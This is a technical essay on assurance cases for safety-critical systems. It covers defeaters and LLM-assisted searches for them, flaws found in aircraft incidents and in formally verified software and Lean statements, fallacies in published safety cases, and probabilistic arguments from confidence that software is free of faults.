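Suppose one team considers five reasons why a car might not stop within 46 metres and eliminates four, which gives 4/5. The team then thinks of five far-fetched reasons and eliminates them all. The count rises to 9/10, although nobody has learned anything important about the brakes. A second team thinks of only two reasons and eliminates both, which gives 2/2. The car also has a software update that delays braking, which neither team has considered. When someone raises this fault, the counts fall to 9/11 and 2/3, although the car is no more dangerous than it was before. The measure therefore tells us nothing about doubts that nobody has raised, and it favours the team that thought of fewer.

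Rushby objected that the count "doesn't behave like a probability". The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, but both have a Baconian count of zero if a team has eliminated none of its doubts about either. This can be a fair description of ignorance, and stating both numbers at least shows how many doubts a team considered. But the count gives the same weight to a trivial doubt and a fatal one. Rushby wanted genuine probabilities, including one for the claim that the team has identified all the defeaters, and wanted the effort spent on each defeater to depend on its risk. He acknowledged that making this practical would take much research.

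### Searching for defeaters with language models

If people overlook defeaters because of habit or confirmation bias, another source of ideas might help. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), called for automation in the search for defeaters, and researchers have since tried using large language models to find them.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two tests of a tool that generates defeaters. In the first, three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters generated by GPT-4 for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beam. Each defeater had to state what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. About 52 per cent gave concrete information on all three points, and about 5 per cent were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In the second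 test, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32 per cent of the generated defeaters to their cases. About 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from the practitioners, and about 30 per cent came only from the model.

These last two figures are the most relevant to completeness, because they suggest that people and models overlook different things. Viger also argues that mistakes are fairly harmless here, since an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That holds for a single defeater, but a long list of plausible ones may still persuade a team that nothing is missing. Reading the list also takes time that the team could have spent thinking.

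It is also hard to tell good defeaters from bad ones. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the grades that two reviewers gave to the same collection, which they count as 172 defeaters. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than chance would produce.

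Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters that the reviewers had mostly agreed about and tested it on the disputed ones. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.84, but it scored only between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with either reviewer alone. The program gave the top grade in 169 of 184 judgements, while the reviewers gave it in 102 and 125, so it would rarely help a team decide which defeaters to discard. The grades also measure how specific a defeater is, and a specific defeater can be unimportant or false.

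Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, used ChatGPT and Gemini to estimate how many defeaters nobody had found yet. He asked each for defeaters to the claims in a report on Hardens, a demonstration safety system for nuclear reactors, and compared the lists. Some entries were nearly identical, such as missing links between requirements and code. Others differed mainly in scope, such as a general warning from ChatGPT about models that leave out too much and the same warning from Gemini about one particular model.

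He then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag n₁ fish, release them, catch n₂ fish later, and count the number m that already have tags. If the second catch is a fair sample, the lake holds about

N = n₁n₂ / m

fish. Two lists of 40 defeaters with 23 in common would give 1,600/23, or about 70. This is roughly the estimate Bloomfield reached for his full lists, and it would leave more than ten defeaters that neither model had found. For the 20 most important defeaters, he estimated a total of about 30.

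He called these figures speculative and "not meaningful", but the method is one of the few ways to estimate how much a search has missed. Its main weakness is that it assumes the two samples are independent, while language models learn from much of the same text. They will tend to find the same defeaters, which increases m and makes the estimated total too low. A defeater that no model would ever produce does not affect the estimate. The models found the general class of the defeater Bloomfield considered key, but not the defeater itself. He also warned that using the models was "somewhat addictive" and could displace actual thought.

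Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, are more sceptical. They reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, six of them about generating defeaters, and concluded that none had shown the idea to be effective. Several studies tested whether a model could reproduce defeaters that people had published. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But these published examples were older than the models, which may have seen them in training, and most were far smaller than a real safety case. Reproducing known defeaters also cannot show that a model finds those that people miss. Viger's study with practitioners partly addresses this limitation, though it had only eight participants.

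Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the percentages from these tests probably understate what current models can do. Graydon and Lehman raise two questions that better models do not settle: whether a model helps more than a simple checklist of defeaters from earlier cases, and what the search adds to ordinary safety analysis. Some published "defeaters" are just system failures, such as a loss of power, which analysts should already have found through a competent FMEA.

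## Where flaws in assured systems have been found

Developers who search for defeaters before a system enters service cannot tell which of their doubts will matter. Accidents, and faults that outsiders find in finished work, give some evidence about this. If Rushby is right that epistemic doubt is the main challenge, most of the flaws found this way should come from mistaken or missing knowledge, and few from bad reasoning.

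### Incidents in commercial aircraft

In the 2013 paper, Rushby traced all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft to either imperfect system-level requirements or top-level software requirements that did not match them. In the slides, he added that none came from a defect in the implementation, but warned that other fields might differ. He did not list or count the incidents in the paper, and referred readers to his earlier *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). Holloway and Johnson take a similar view in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, where they argue that software system safety is mainly about epistemic questions. They had earlier listed 21 basic ones.

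Only the first of Rushby's two origins is clearly epistemic. The second can be a question of logic, because if engineers have written both sets of requirements precisely, a solver might be able to check whether the software requirements imply the system requirements. So although Rushby attributes none of the incidents to programming errors, his statement does not show how many came from ignorance of the world and how many from errors in deriving the software requirements from the system requirements.

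### The fuel emergency on G-VATL

Rushby's example of software that was correct but imperfect comes from an Airbus A340-642 registered as G-VATL. On 8 February 2005 it was flying from Hong Kong to London for Virgin Atlantic. It had 293 passengers and 18 crew on board, according to the first bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005). The account below follows the AAIB's *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007).

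Each of the aircraft's four engines draws fuel from its own inner wing tank. During the flight, two computers, a master and a slave, refill these tanks from the centre, outer wing and trim tanks. The slave is supposed to take over if it is in better health than the master.

At 19:34 UTC the master lost the outputs that controlled the transfer, and fuel stopped flowing into the inner tanks. Nearly eight hours later, at 38,000 feet in Dutch airspace, engine 1 ran out of fuel. The pilots suspected a leak. A few minutes later engine 4 began to lose power, so they opened the valves connecting the engines' fuel supplies, and engine 4 recovered. They then saw that its tank also read empty. They tried to transfer fuel manually and partly succeeded, but the display did not show the usual signs of a transfer, so the commander diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines. There had been no leak,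 and the aircraft still carried enough fuel to reach London.

The designers had provided several safeguards against this. The slave could have taken over, but the AAIB thinks that earlier failures had probably given it a lower health rating, so the master remained in charge although it was no longer working properly. The master should have warned the crew, but its connections to the data bus had failed too. A separate unit could signal that fuel was low. The flight warning computers ignored this signal because their logic accepted it only if both fuel computers had failed, and the slave was still reporting fuel quantities.

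Each of these rules looks sensible on its own. The designers presumably made the system ignore the backup signal because they expected any working fuel computer to make it unnecessary. This premise was false when the master could not transmit and the slave was not in charge, and to that extent the flaw was epistemic. But anyone who had listed "the master cannot transmit" as a possible failure could have worked out the rest from the rules, without learning anything more about the world. If the designers had considered that failure and still expected a warning, they made a mistake in logic.

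The AAIB asked Airbus to change how the computers choose a master and to let the backup signal always trigger a warning. It also asked European and American regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning for each engine's feed tank on large aeroplanes. European rules already required independent warnings on small aeroplanes and helicopters. This gap fits Rushby's claim well, because a perfect implementation of the existing requirements would not have closed it.

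### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby's 2013 slides also state that software had caused no plane crashes. That changed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The program did what its designers had specified, so the accidents fit Rushby's statement about implementation defects. The false premises were about the world outside the program, namely how dangerous a wrong sensor reading would be and how quickly pilots would recognise the problem and respond. Part of the mistake, as on G-VATL, was failing to work out the consequences of a known fact, in this case that sensors fail.

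In 2020 Rushby wrote that MCAS appeared to have "violated every principle and process of safety engineering and assurance". He blamed the Fukushima nuclear accident on an inappropriate assessment of hazards, and treated both as failures of the assurance process. That seems reasonable for his purpose of explaining why assurance works when people do it properly. But a tally of where flaws arise should include both, because a regulator has to decide whether to trust an assurance case before knowing whether its authors followed the process.

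### Why coding faults may be rare in the record

Aircraft developers check code much more heavily than most programmers do, because nearly all of DO-178C concerns correctness. This could produce Rushby's pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that a project makes 90 coding mistakes and 10 requirements mistakes, and that its checks remove 99 per cent of the coding mistakes but only half of the requirements mistakes. On average, 0.9 coding mistakes and 5 requirements mistakes remain, so about 85 per cent of the surviving mistakes are in the requirements, although 90 per cent of the original ones were in the code. If the checks removed only 90 per cent of the coding mistakes, 9 would remain, and most of the surviving mistakes would be in the code.

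The aviation record is therefore good evidence about where further effort on an aircraft would help most, but it only weakly supports the claim that code needs little checking.

Incidents are also a selected sample of faults, because investigators rarely see a fault that a reset cures unless it contributes to something worse. Before G-VATL's flight, fault indications from the fuel computers were common, because two processes that check each other ran on unsynchronised clocks. If one computer failed in flight and a reset cured it, crews did not have to record the event in the technical log.

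A claim about the origin of all incidents also needs a known cause for each one, and some faults leave too little evidence to classify. The journalist Kieran Daly reported on another Virgin Atlantic A340, which declared a fuel emergency while flying from Tokyo to London in September 1994. The crew had misleading fuel readings and two problems with the flight management software. The second problem wiped out both pilots' map displays. The aircraft's test equipment recorded the fault, but nobody could reproduce it.

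### Bugs in software with a machine-checked proof

Programs that people have formally verified offer a more direct test. If proof removes logic doubt, any remaining bugs should lie outside the proof.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and the rules for those exchanges, called protocols, are hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, partly with a tool that duplicated network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

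Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when the network delivered a request in pieces. The proof of another server did not cover memory use, and that server crashed when a function generated from verified code ran out of memory after one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

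Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did this anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee this behavior and did not consider the omission a bug. In Chapar, a check in an example program tested the wrong variable and so could never fail.

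The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a theorem prover that crashed because its libraries were of the wrong type. The program that managed the verification read only the first message in the prover's output, so it missed the crash and declared every program correct, even one that asserted a falsehood. The third bug had a similar effect when a user interrupted the verifier.

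*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. Csmith generates random programs, translates each with several compilers and compares the results. If the translated programs print different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. The team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers over three years.

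One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of its translation correct. Yang and colleagues describe six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, though a later tool caught the resulting invalid instructions. Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, although they found some in those of every other compiler. By early 2011 they had tested its latest development version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code.

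| Location of the bug | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol or translation | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code and its surroundings | 11 | 6 |
| Specification | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 |

The table omits a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not describe in detail. Of the other 24 bugs, 21 were in the assumptions and specifications around the proofs, and Rushby would call doubts about these epistemic. The three tool bugs raise logic doubt because they could lead people to believe in a proof that did not exist. Rushby's caveat about the soundness of tools allows for this.

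However, whether a flaw raises an epistemic doubt or a logic doubt depends on where the proof stops. One of Verdi's bugs destroyed data because the program deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one. For someone relying on the proof, this was a false premise about storage, but for the person who wrote the storage code, it was an ordinary programming mistake that a larger proof could have excluded. After Yang and colleagues reported bugs in CompCert, its main developer extended the proof to cover some of the code where they had found them. For CompCert's users, an epistemic doubt about that code thus became a logic doubt, which the proof settled.

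Proof does seem to have removed one class of errors, protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger, had many more users and did much more. Three verified prototypes are also a small sample, and the search may have missed bugs.

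Specifications can be tested too. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that damages a program and checks whether it still passes verification. If the damaged program passes, the specification may not require the part that the tool disabled. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, though for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average.

### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

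Mathematicians now face the same problem on a large scale. Many write theorems in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant.

A familiar symbol can have a different meaning in a formal language. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way to audit Lean proofs, lists this among the errors it found in practice. Lean gives every division and subtraction an answer, so dividing by zero yields 0, as does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. Suppose an engineer defines a car's safety margin as 46 − d, where d is its stopping distance in whole metres, and asks Lean to prove that the margin is never negative. If both numbers are natural numbers, the proof succeeds for every car, even one that needs 60 metres to stop, because Lean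 evaluates 46 − 60 as 0.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for flaws in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a machine could certify the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradicted each other. Many of the versions share problems and many of the warnings may be harmless, so these counts are not error rates.

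They also describe a flaw in Lean itself. Before version 4.20.0, one command could report success even when the kernel had not checked the proof. At least three proofs attributed to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Like the faults in IronFleet's tools, the bug belongs under logic doubt.

A smaller study gives a better idea of how often careful people misstate a theorem. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). They reviewed every statement and then had AI models audit them.

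| Result of the AI audit | Statements |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written | 7 |
| The Lean version was wrong | 11 |

After expert review, 22 per cent of the Lean statements were wrong. Most of the seven slips in the papers were trivial. For instance, one theorem gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a certain size. The bound fails if the size is 1, because the logarithm is then zero, so the authors had tacitly assumed a size of at least 2. Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, had received 511 corrections for misstatements by October 2026.

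The proofs took less time to produce than the statements. Browning and colleagues put the 50 statements on a public site in August 2026, and within seven weeks people using AI provers had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them. The provers were formalising results that mathematicians had already proved, but the difference in speed still supports Rushby's expectation that once machines handle the reasoning, the remaining work is to make sure they have proved the right thing. However, he expected that work to need human insight, and here AI models found errors that the human reviewers had missed.

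*ProofVMM* traced 21 supporting theorems in one submission to a site called Prove2Me. The kernel had accepted all 21, but none lay on the path to the target theorem, which remained unproved. Lean would not have accepted the target with this gap in the reasoning, but a reader who only counted the proved theorems could have missed it.

### Fallacies in three published safety cases

All of this evidence favours Rushby's emphasis on knowledge, but most of it comes from systems or statements whose reasoning people had already checked with unusual care. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues instead looked for bad reasoning in real, ordinary safety cases, and found it in all three they examined. Graydon's remark that none of the fallacies was strictly formal refers to this study.

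The researchers found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The first concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. The second concerned a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, meant to stay safe for ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of safety across all European airspace. Two of the researchers independently read each argument, marked what they considered faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

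| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The final lists contain 45 fallacies, and the totals imply that only eight had been marked by both reviewers. In the vertical separation case, each found two examples of ambiguous language, but not the same two. Some of the difference arose because reviewer A stopped marking one bad inference after the first few of its 15 appearances in that case. Counting that inference once would reduce the final list for the case from 29 fallacies to 15.

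The disagreement supports Rushby's worry about leaving people to trace the inferences in a large document. Reviewers still do this work by hand. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise. How much a theorem prover would help depends on the type of fallacy. The last column below estimates this generously, assuming that the author translates the argument honestly and adds no rules to cover the gaps.

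| Fallacy | Number | Would the proof fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons given do not support the claim | 16 | Yes, unless another premise is enough |
| The argument supports a different conclusion | 3 | Yes |
| The parts are safe, so the whole is safe | 2 | Yes |
| Key evidence is missing | 5 | Probably, at the unsupported premise |
| The language is vague or ambiguous | 10 | No |
| The material is irrelevant | 5 | No |
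| The evidence is too thin for a general claim | 4 | No |

On this estimate, a prover would expose at most 26 of the 45, or 12 of 31 if the repeated inference counts once. For example, it could catch a flaw in the whole-airspace case, which argued from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole airspace without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to another. A prover could not complete that step unless the author added the bad rule that the whole airspace is safe if every region is.

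A prover would not detect ambiguous language, as in the Desert Bank example, and it cannot judge whether evidence is sufficient. Irrelevant premises do not invalidate a proof, but they can hide a weak argument from human readers. In the vertical separation case, for example, only one of the four premises offered for the validity of the pilots' training design was relevant. The other three showed only that parts of the training had been specified.

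Greenwell and colleagues were unlikely to find that epistemic doubt was the larger problem, because they judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and chose cases that did not require expert knowledge. Even so, one of their criticisms was epistemic. The Swiss case relied on the assumption that anyone who disturbed the waste in future would have roughly present-day technology, which is hard to know about the next ten million years. The study also does not show that any of the fallacies led to harm, and a system may be safe even if the case for it is badly argued.

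### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod fleet had both kinds of flaw. One of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case was recent at the time and was meant to find and deal with such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, severely criticised it in the Nimrod Review (2009). Rushby cites the review as proof that doubts about how well people evaluate large safety cases "are not idle".

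Some of the faults were epistemic. Haddon-Cave found factual errors in the assessment of the compartment where the fire probably began, and a prover would have accepted these as premises. Others were visible in the argument itself. When the contractor presented the work as complete, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Even a reader who knew nothing about aircraft could see from the developers' own list that it did not follow that they had dealt with the hazards.

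Haddon-Cave also found that many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, which helps explain why nobody caught either sort of fault. A prover would have stopped at the first open hazard, but this would have helped only if the people preparing the case had wanted to know whether the argument held.

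## From doubts to a degree of confidence

Most of those flaws were discovered after the systems were in use. A certifier has to decide whether to approve a system before then, and some industries set a numerical target. In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually take this to mean fewer than one such failure per billion flight hours. It is not obvious how to translate doubts about knowledge and reasoning into such a figure.

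### Why testing cannot do it alone

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the system and count its failures. But if a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. One way to see this is to treat each hour as a separate trial with an unknown failure probability q, and to suppose that every value of q from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving another n hours is then

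∫(1 − q)²ⁿ dq / ∫(1 − q)ⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(2n + 1),

which is close to one half when n is large. Even this modest assurance about the next billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once it would still take more than a century.

Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about 0.001 per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. That is not enough for aircraft software, so developers rely on guidelines instead. Under DO-178C, software whose failure rate must stay below one in ten million per hour has to meet 69 objectives. Software limited to one in a billion has to meet 71, and independent people must do more of the checking. Nobody has shown that two more objectives make software a hundred times more reliable. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) write in *Software fault-freeness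 and reliability predictions* that there is no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from a particular set of precautions.

### The probability that software is perfect

Rushby answers that the extra work makes us more confident that the software is perfect, or free of critical faults. We can express that confidence as a subjective probability, which we can also interpret as a frequency. It is the proportion of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same task and checked equally thoroughly.

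A fault in a program is not random, since the same circumstances will trigger it every time. Chance enters because nobody can predict when those circumstances will arise. For a randomly chosen demand, the rules of probability give

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero and

P(fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails | imperfect).

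This step would not work with correctness in place of perfection, because a program that meets a mistaken specification can still fail.

Rushby applies the formula to the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers traditionally assure these systems by random testing, and it is very expensive to demonstrate a failure probability of 0.0001 that way. In effect, they set P(imperfect) to 1 and rely entirely on the tests. If the assurance case justifies a value of 0.1, the tests only have to show that imperfect software would fail with probability 0.001, since 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. At 99 per cent statistical confidence, this reduces the number of failure-free demands needed from about 46,000 to about 4,600.

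The assessor does not know either probability exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to be careful or careless, and puts the two probabilities at 0.01 and 0.0001 for careful developers and at 0.19 and 0.0019 for careless ones. The averages are 0.1 and 0.001, as before, but the average of the products is about 0.00018, nearly twice the product of the averages. Multiplying the averages is safe only if the assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities are independent. Otherwise, the assessor needs a more conservative calculation.

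### Surviving the life of a fleet

Aircraft developers test whole aircraft extensively but take no formal credit for it when they certify the software. In terms of the formula, they assume that imperfect software always fails, so P(imperfect) itself would have to be below one in a billion. Rushby considers even one in ten million unlikely. He therefore asks a different question, which is how likely the software is to survive n demands without failing. If p is the probability that it has no faults, and f is the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand, then

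P(survives n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. This matters when comparing two programs that are each expected to fail once in 100,000 demands. Program A certainly has a fault, with f = 0.00001. Program B has a 0.9 chance of having no fault, but if it has one, f = 0.0001.

| Demands | Chance that A survives | Chance that B survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
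| 10,000 | 0.905 | 0.937 |
| 100,000 | 0.368 | 0.900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.900 |

All the aircraft of one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights. Over that many flights, A will almost certainly fail, while B still has a 0.9 chance of never failing. Even 0.9 confidence in freedom from faults therefore supports a claim about the whole fleet that no feasible amount of testing could. Rushby (2020) calls this analysis the only credible scientific explanation he knows for how certification works in practice.

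A 0.9 probability that the software has no fault is not enough on its own. The certifier also needs evidence that the software will rarely fail if it does have a fault. If regulators certify ten types of aircraft on the 0.9 probability alone, they should expect one of them to have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a fault that causes a failure on 1 per cent of flights, which would seem unacceptable even if the fault had only a one in ten chance of existing.

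### What earlier operation adds

Some of that evidence can come from operation without failures. If the software has already survived t demands, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it will survive m more:

[p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ᵗ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ᵗ].

Choosing f is difficult, and Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that software experts can judge it well. People become good at estimating probabilities when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

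Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use the value of f that gives the worst prediction, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. This value lies between 0 and 1, because a single success would almost rule out a fault if f were close to 1, and faulty software would hardly ever fail if f were close to 0. They proved that spreading belief over many values of f cannot give a lower prediction. Suppose p is 0.9, the software has survived 1,000 demands, and it will face 100 more. The worst value of f is then about 0.001, and the software still has a 0.996 chance of surviving. The table gives the method's results for large numbers of demands.

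| Future demands compared with past ones | Worst-case chance of survival if p = 0.5 | Worst-case chance of survival if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| As many | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Ten times as many | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| A hundred times as many | 0.52 | 0.905 |

A clean record therefore supports a strong prediction for a similar period to come, but a weaker one for longer periods, until the prediction falls back to p. For an aircraft, predicting ten times as far ahead as the record goes would still require 100 million hours of testing to cover a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's solution is to certify in stages. At first, the regulator only needs confidence in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough for this. Operating those aircraft then builds the record that supports the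 next stage.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking the worst-case value of f for one prediction and using it to calculate something else, such as an updated probability of perfection, because the worst value depends on the exact question. For example, assuming that faulty software fails on every demand looks very pessimistic, but after one successful flight it implies that the software is certainly perfect.

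### Justifying the 0.9

Rushby takes a confidence of 0.9 to mean that, of ten systems assured in the same way, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. As support, he cites civil aviation, where nobody has attributed a catastrophic failure to software assured to the highest level of DO-178C or its predecessor. He says this is still true after the 737 MAX crashes because, as far as anyone knows, MCAS met its requirements.

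Under that defence, software that faithfully implements dangerous requirements counts as a success, so the record is evidence of correctness rather than perfection. The certifier then needs a separate figure for confidence that the requirements are safe. If that figure is 0.9, and confidence that the software meets the requirements is also 0.9, the certifier can be sure only that the combined confidence is at least 0.8.

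Another problem is that a long record without failures cannot prove that earlier products had no faults, since a fault may cause failures only in rare circumstances. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such products as either perfect or so nearly perfect that their small failure probability makes little difference. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* also discusses the use of operating experience from similar systems. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed experiments to test whether confidence in freedom from faults leads to sound predictions of operation without failures.

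### A simple backup for a complex system

The probability of perfection is also useful when a system has a backup. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, far too many to plausibly claim that it is perfect, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

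Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such channels would be wrong, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in ten is hard, and each channel fails on 1 per cent of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if the channels fail independently among the hard demands, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of all demands, or ten in a million.

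Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that assessors can use. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

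Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand, even when a hard demand makes A more likely to fail. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.1, the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. This bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does.

As with a single channel, an assessor is unsure of both numbers, and beliefs about them may be linked, for example because the same people identified the hazards that both channels must handle. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a conservative result. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continued this work, and *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd)* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extended it to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

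A backup can also cause trouble by acting when it should not. Two channels that can each shut down a reactor will miss fewer emergencies but may produce more false alarms. Rushby classes the blank displays on Flight 903 as a case of acting wrongly, and the missing fuel warning on G-VATL as a case of failing to act. Littlewood and Rushby analyse both kinds of failure, including in designs where a simple monitor can shut down a complex system.

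### Adding the two doubts

Epistemic doubt and logic doubt enter these formulas through the probability of imperfection. Suppose the top claim of an assurance case is that the system is perfect. If the reasoning is valid and every premise is true, the claim is true. The case can fail to establish its claim only if the reasoning is invalid or at least one premise is false, so

P(imperfect) ≤ P(case fails to establish its claim) ≤ P(invalid reasoning) + P(false premise).

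This illustrative bound uses elementary probability, and it holds even if the two kinds of mistake tend to occur together. The numbers below are invented.

| What the developers have done | Invalid reasoning | False premise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the case by hand | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| Checked the reasoning by machine | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| Made the reasoning infallible | 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
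| Checked it by machine and halved the doubt about the premises | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

The first machine check nearly halves the bound, but further proof can lower it by at most 0.001. The developers gain far more from better evidence about the premises, which supports Rushby's advice to concentrate on them.

The second row may overstate the benefit of machine checking. Writing an argument in formal logic can turn a doubtful step into a doubtful premise, as happened with the rule about joint hazards in Holloway's case. If 0.03 of the original logic doubt was about such rules, it moves to the next column and the bound falls only to 0.081.

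Doubt about a case also limits how small a risk the developers can credibly claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not ok,

where P_ok is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not ok is the risk without it. Suppose the developers claim one accident in a million years, and the certifier is 95 per cent confident in their argument but expects one in a thousand years if it is wrong. The overall risk is about 51 in a million per year. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the claimed risk even smaller would achieve almost nothing.

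### Arguments with many premises

The figure of 0.05 for a false premise has to cover every premise in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two ways to combine confidence in separate claims. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each:

confidence in the parent claim = c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₙ.

This is exact if the claims are independent and the parent claim is true only when all of them are. The more cautious rule adds the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

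doubt about the parent claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ.

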